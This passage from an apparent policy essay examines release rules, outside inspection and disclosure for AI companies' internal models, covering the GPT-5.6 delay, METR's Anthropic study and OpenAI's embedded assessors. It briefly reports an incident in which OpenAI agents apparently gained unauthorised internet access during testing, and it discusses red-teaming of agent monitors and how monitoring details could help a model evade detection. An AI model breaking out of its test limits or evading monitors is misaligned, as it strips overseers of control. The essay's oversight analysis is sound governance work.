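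The sample is also small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually worried about the subject. An AI model sorted the transcripts into the three groups of answers. The outcome so far is mixed. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but restricted Mythos 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 but kept a research model of similar size internal.

#### The delay to GPT-5.6

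The clearest case of a government delaying a release is GPT-5.6. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer it only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials were worried about the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

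OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 partners. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such severe limits. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework for such reviews did not yet exist, so OpenAI was following a request rather than a written procedure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the public got the model on 9 July.

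The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI was already considering a staggered release, so the request may have delayed the full release by less than that, unless the talks with officials also pushed back the preview's start. Fewer outsiders could examine the model during the preview, but the government probably learned more about it than it would have from an ordinary launch.

The review also concerned the model OpenAI wanted to sell. On 27 June, the day after the preview began, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite the alert about its agents' behaviour. A review tied to a release can occupy a company's experts while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, but the dates make it possible.

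#### Other delays in 2026

Companies delayed other models voluntarily. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, two months before the executive order on frontier models. In August OpenAI postponed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, when no release rule applied to it. The June order against Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Because it restricted internal use too, it could not have shifted the models toward internal use in the way a pure release rule might.

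The evidence that release rules have kept models internal therefore consists of one delay of about two weeks. This is weak support for the worry, but the evidence is still early. Companies might respond differently to a licensing requirement or a long review, and a company that abandoned a release because of a rule would have little reason to announce it.

To test properly whether the American framework keeps models inside companies longer, researchers would need two dates for each model: when staff first used it for real work and when the public first got it. No company regularly publishes the first date. With both, researchers could check whether the gap grew after the framework took effect in August 2026. Open-weight models, which the framework exempts, could serve as a comparison group, although the companies that publish weights differ in other ways.

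### Inspecting a company

Supporters of release rules can reply that a model inside a company is at least in a known place. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they have offices, records and employees. Officials can question these companies, but not the thousands of anonymous people who run downloaded weights. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and other states asked the company to preserve documents.

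In other industries, officials can inspect work before anything goes on sale. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and that drug companies submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. AI companies are subject to nothing similar, so outside inspection has depended mainly on voluntary agreements.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of one such agreement. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, along with information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically. It reviews each company as a whole instead of waiting for a release, so keeping a model internal would not avoid the review. The weakness is that participation was voluntary and the companies approved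 what METR could publish.

Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Such a test helps only if the company gives the inspector access and then fixes the weaknesses.

#### METR at Anthropic

METR carried out a longer study of Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

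METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method of analysis. A fixed waiting period before release holds back more progress when models improve faster. At twice the old pace, a 30-day review keeps from the public as much improvement as 60 days used to bring. Across METR's full range, the equivalent is 33 to 87 days.

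METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but acting on it also benefits the company by letting it decide what its critics can quote. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot judge for themselves.

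METR won the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Without that right, they might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

The study also let an outsider check the company's claims about itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a report that Anthropic published in August, which METR could compare with the private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Neither a reader of the public report nor a regulator who received only a summary could have worked this out.

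#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will study whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

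Apollo's project covers the stage at which the July trouble began, which a review before release would miss. Critics still think the access is too limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack chats. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably discourage someone who wanted to report a problem quietly.

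OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presents it as meeting its White House accord commitments, which are weaker than that promise. The assessors can publish some of their findings and Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, so outsiders should eventually be able to judge how useful the access was.

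Companies are easier to inspect than a scattered public, but for now they largely decide who inspects them, for how long and what outsiders learn. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. A release rule solves none of these problems. Officials would need a separate power to inspect companies whether or not they planned to release a model.

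### What companies could disclose

Regular disclosure would be cheaper than placing inspectors inside every company. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests of AI research skill; share of computing power that goes to internal models; how the models differ from public ones |
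| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and other controls; how the company has tried to defeat them |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

Charnock and colleagues count any model that does sensitive work inside a company as an internal model, even if customers can use it too. Kwon and Casper's narrower definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, so it would have left out GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hugging Face break-in supports the broader definition, because a model on public sale was involved while running under reduced safeguards.

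Disclosure also has risks. If a company revealed that it had moved most of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might hurry to do the same. Details of its monitoring could help an attacker or a badly behaved model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public short summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors, sometimes publishing them after a delay. The public would then have to rely on those regulators or auditors, as it already relies on METR in Anthropic's case.

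The list can be checked against the July break-in. Test scores would have shown that OpenAI's research model was good at hacking, which the company already knew. A full answer about monitoring would have been more useful. It would have shown that the software used to monitor models' reasoning did not cover the cybersecurity tests, and an outside reader might have asked why.

Periodic reports could still have come too late. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The first sign of trouble in OpenAI's training runs dates from 12 May, about 60 days before the break-in, so a 90-day report or a quarterly summary under SB 53 could have arrived after it. A duty to report unauthorised internet access within days would have given officials a chance to act in late May, if the staff who saw it recognised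 that it had to be reported.
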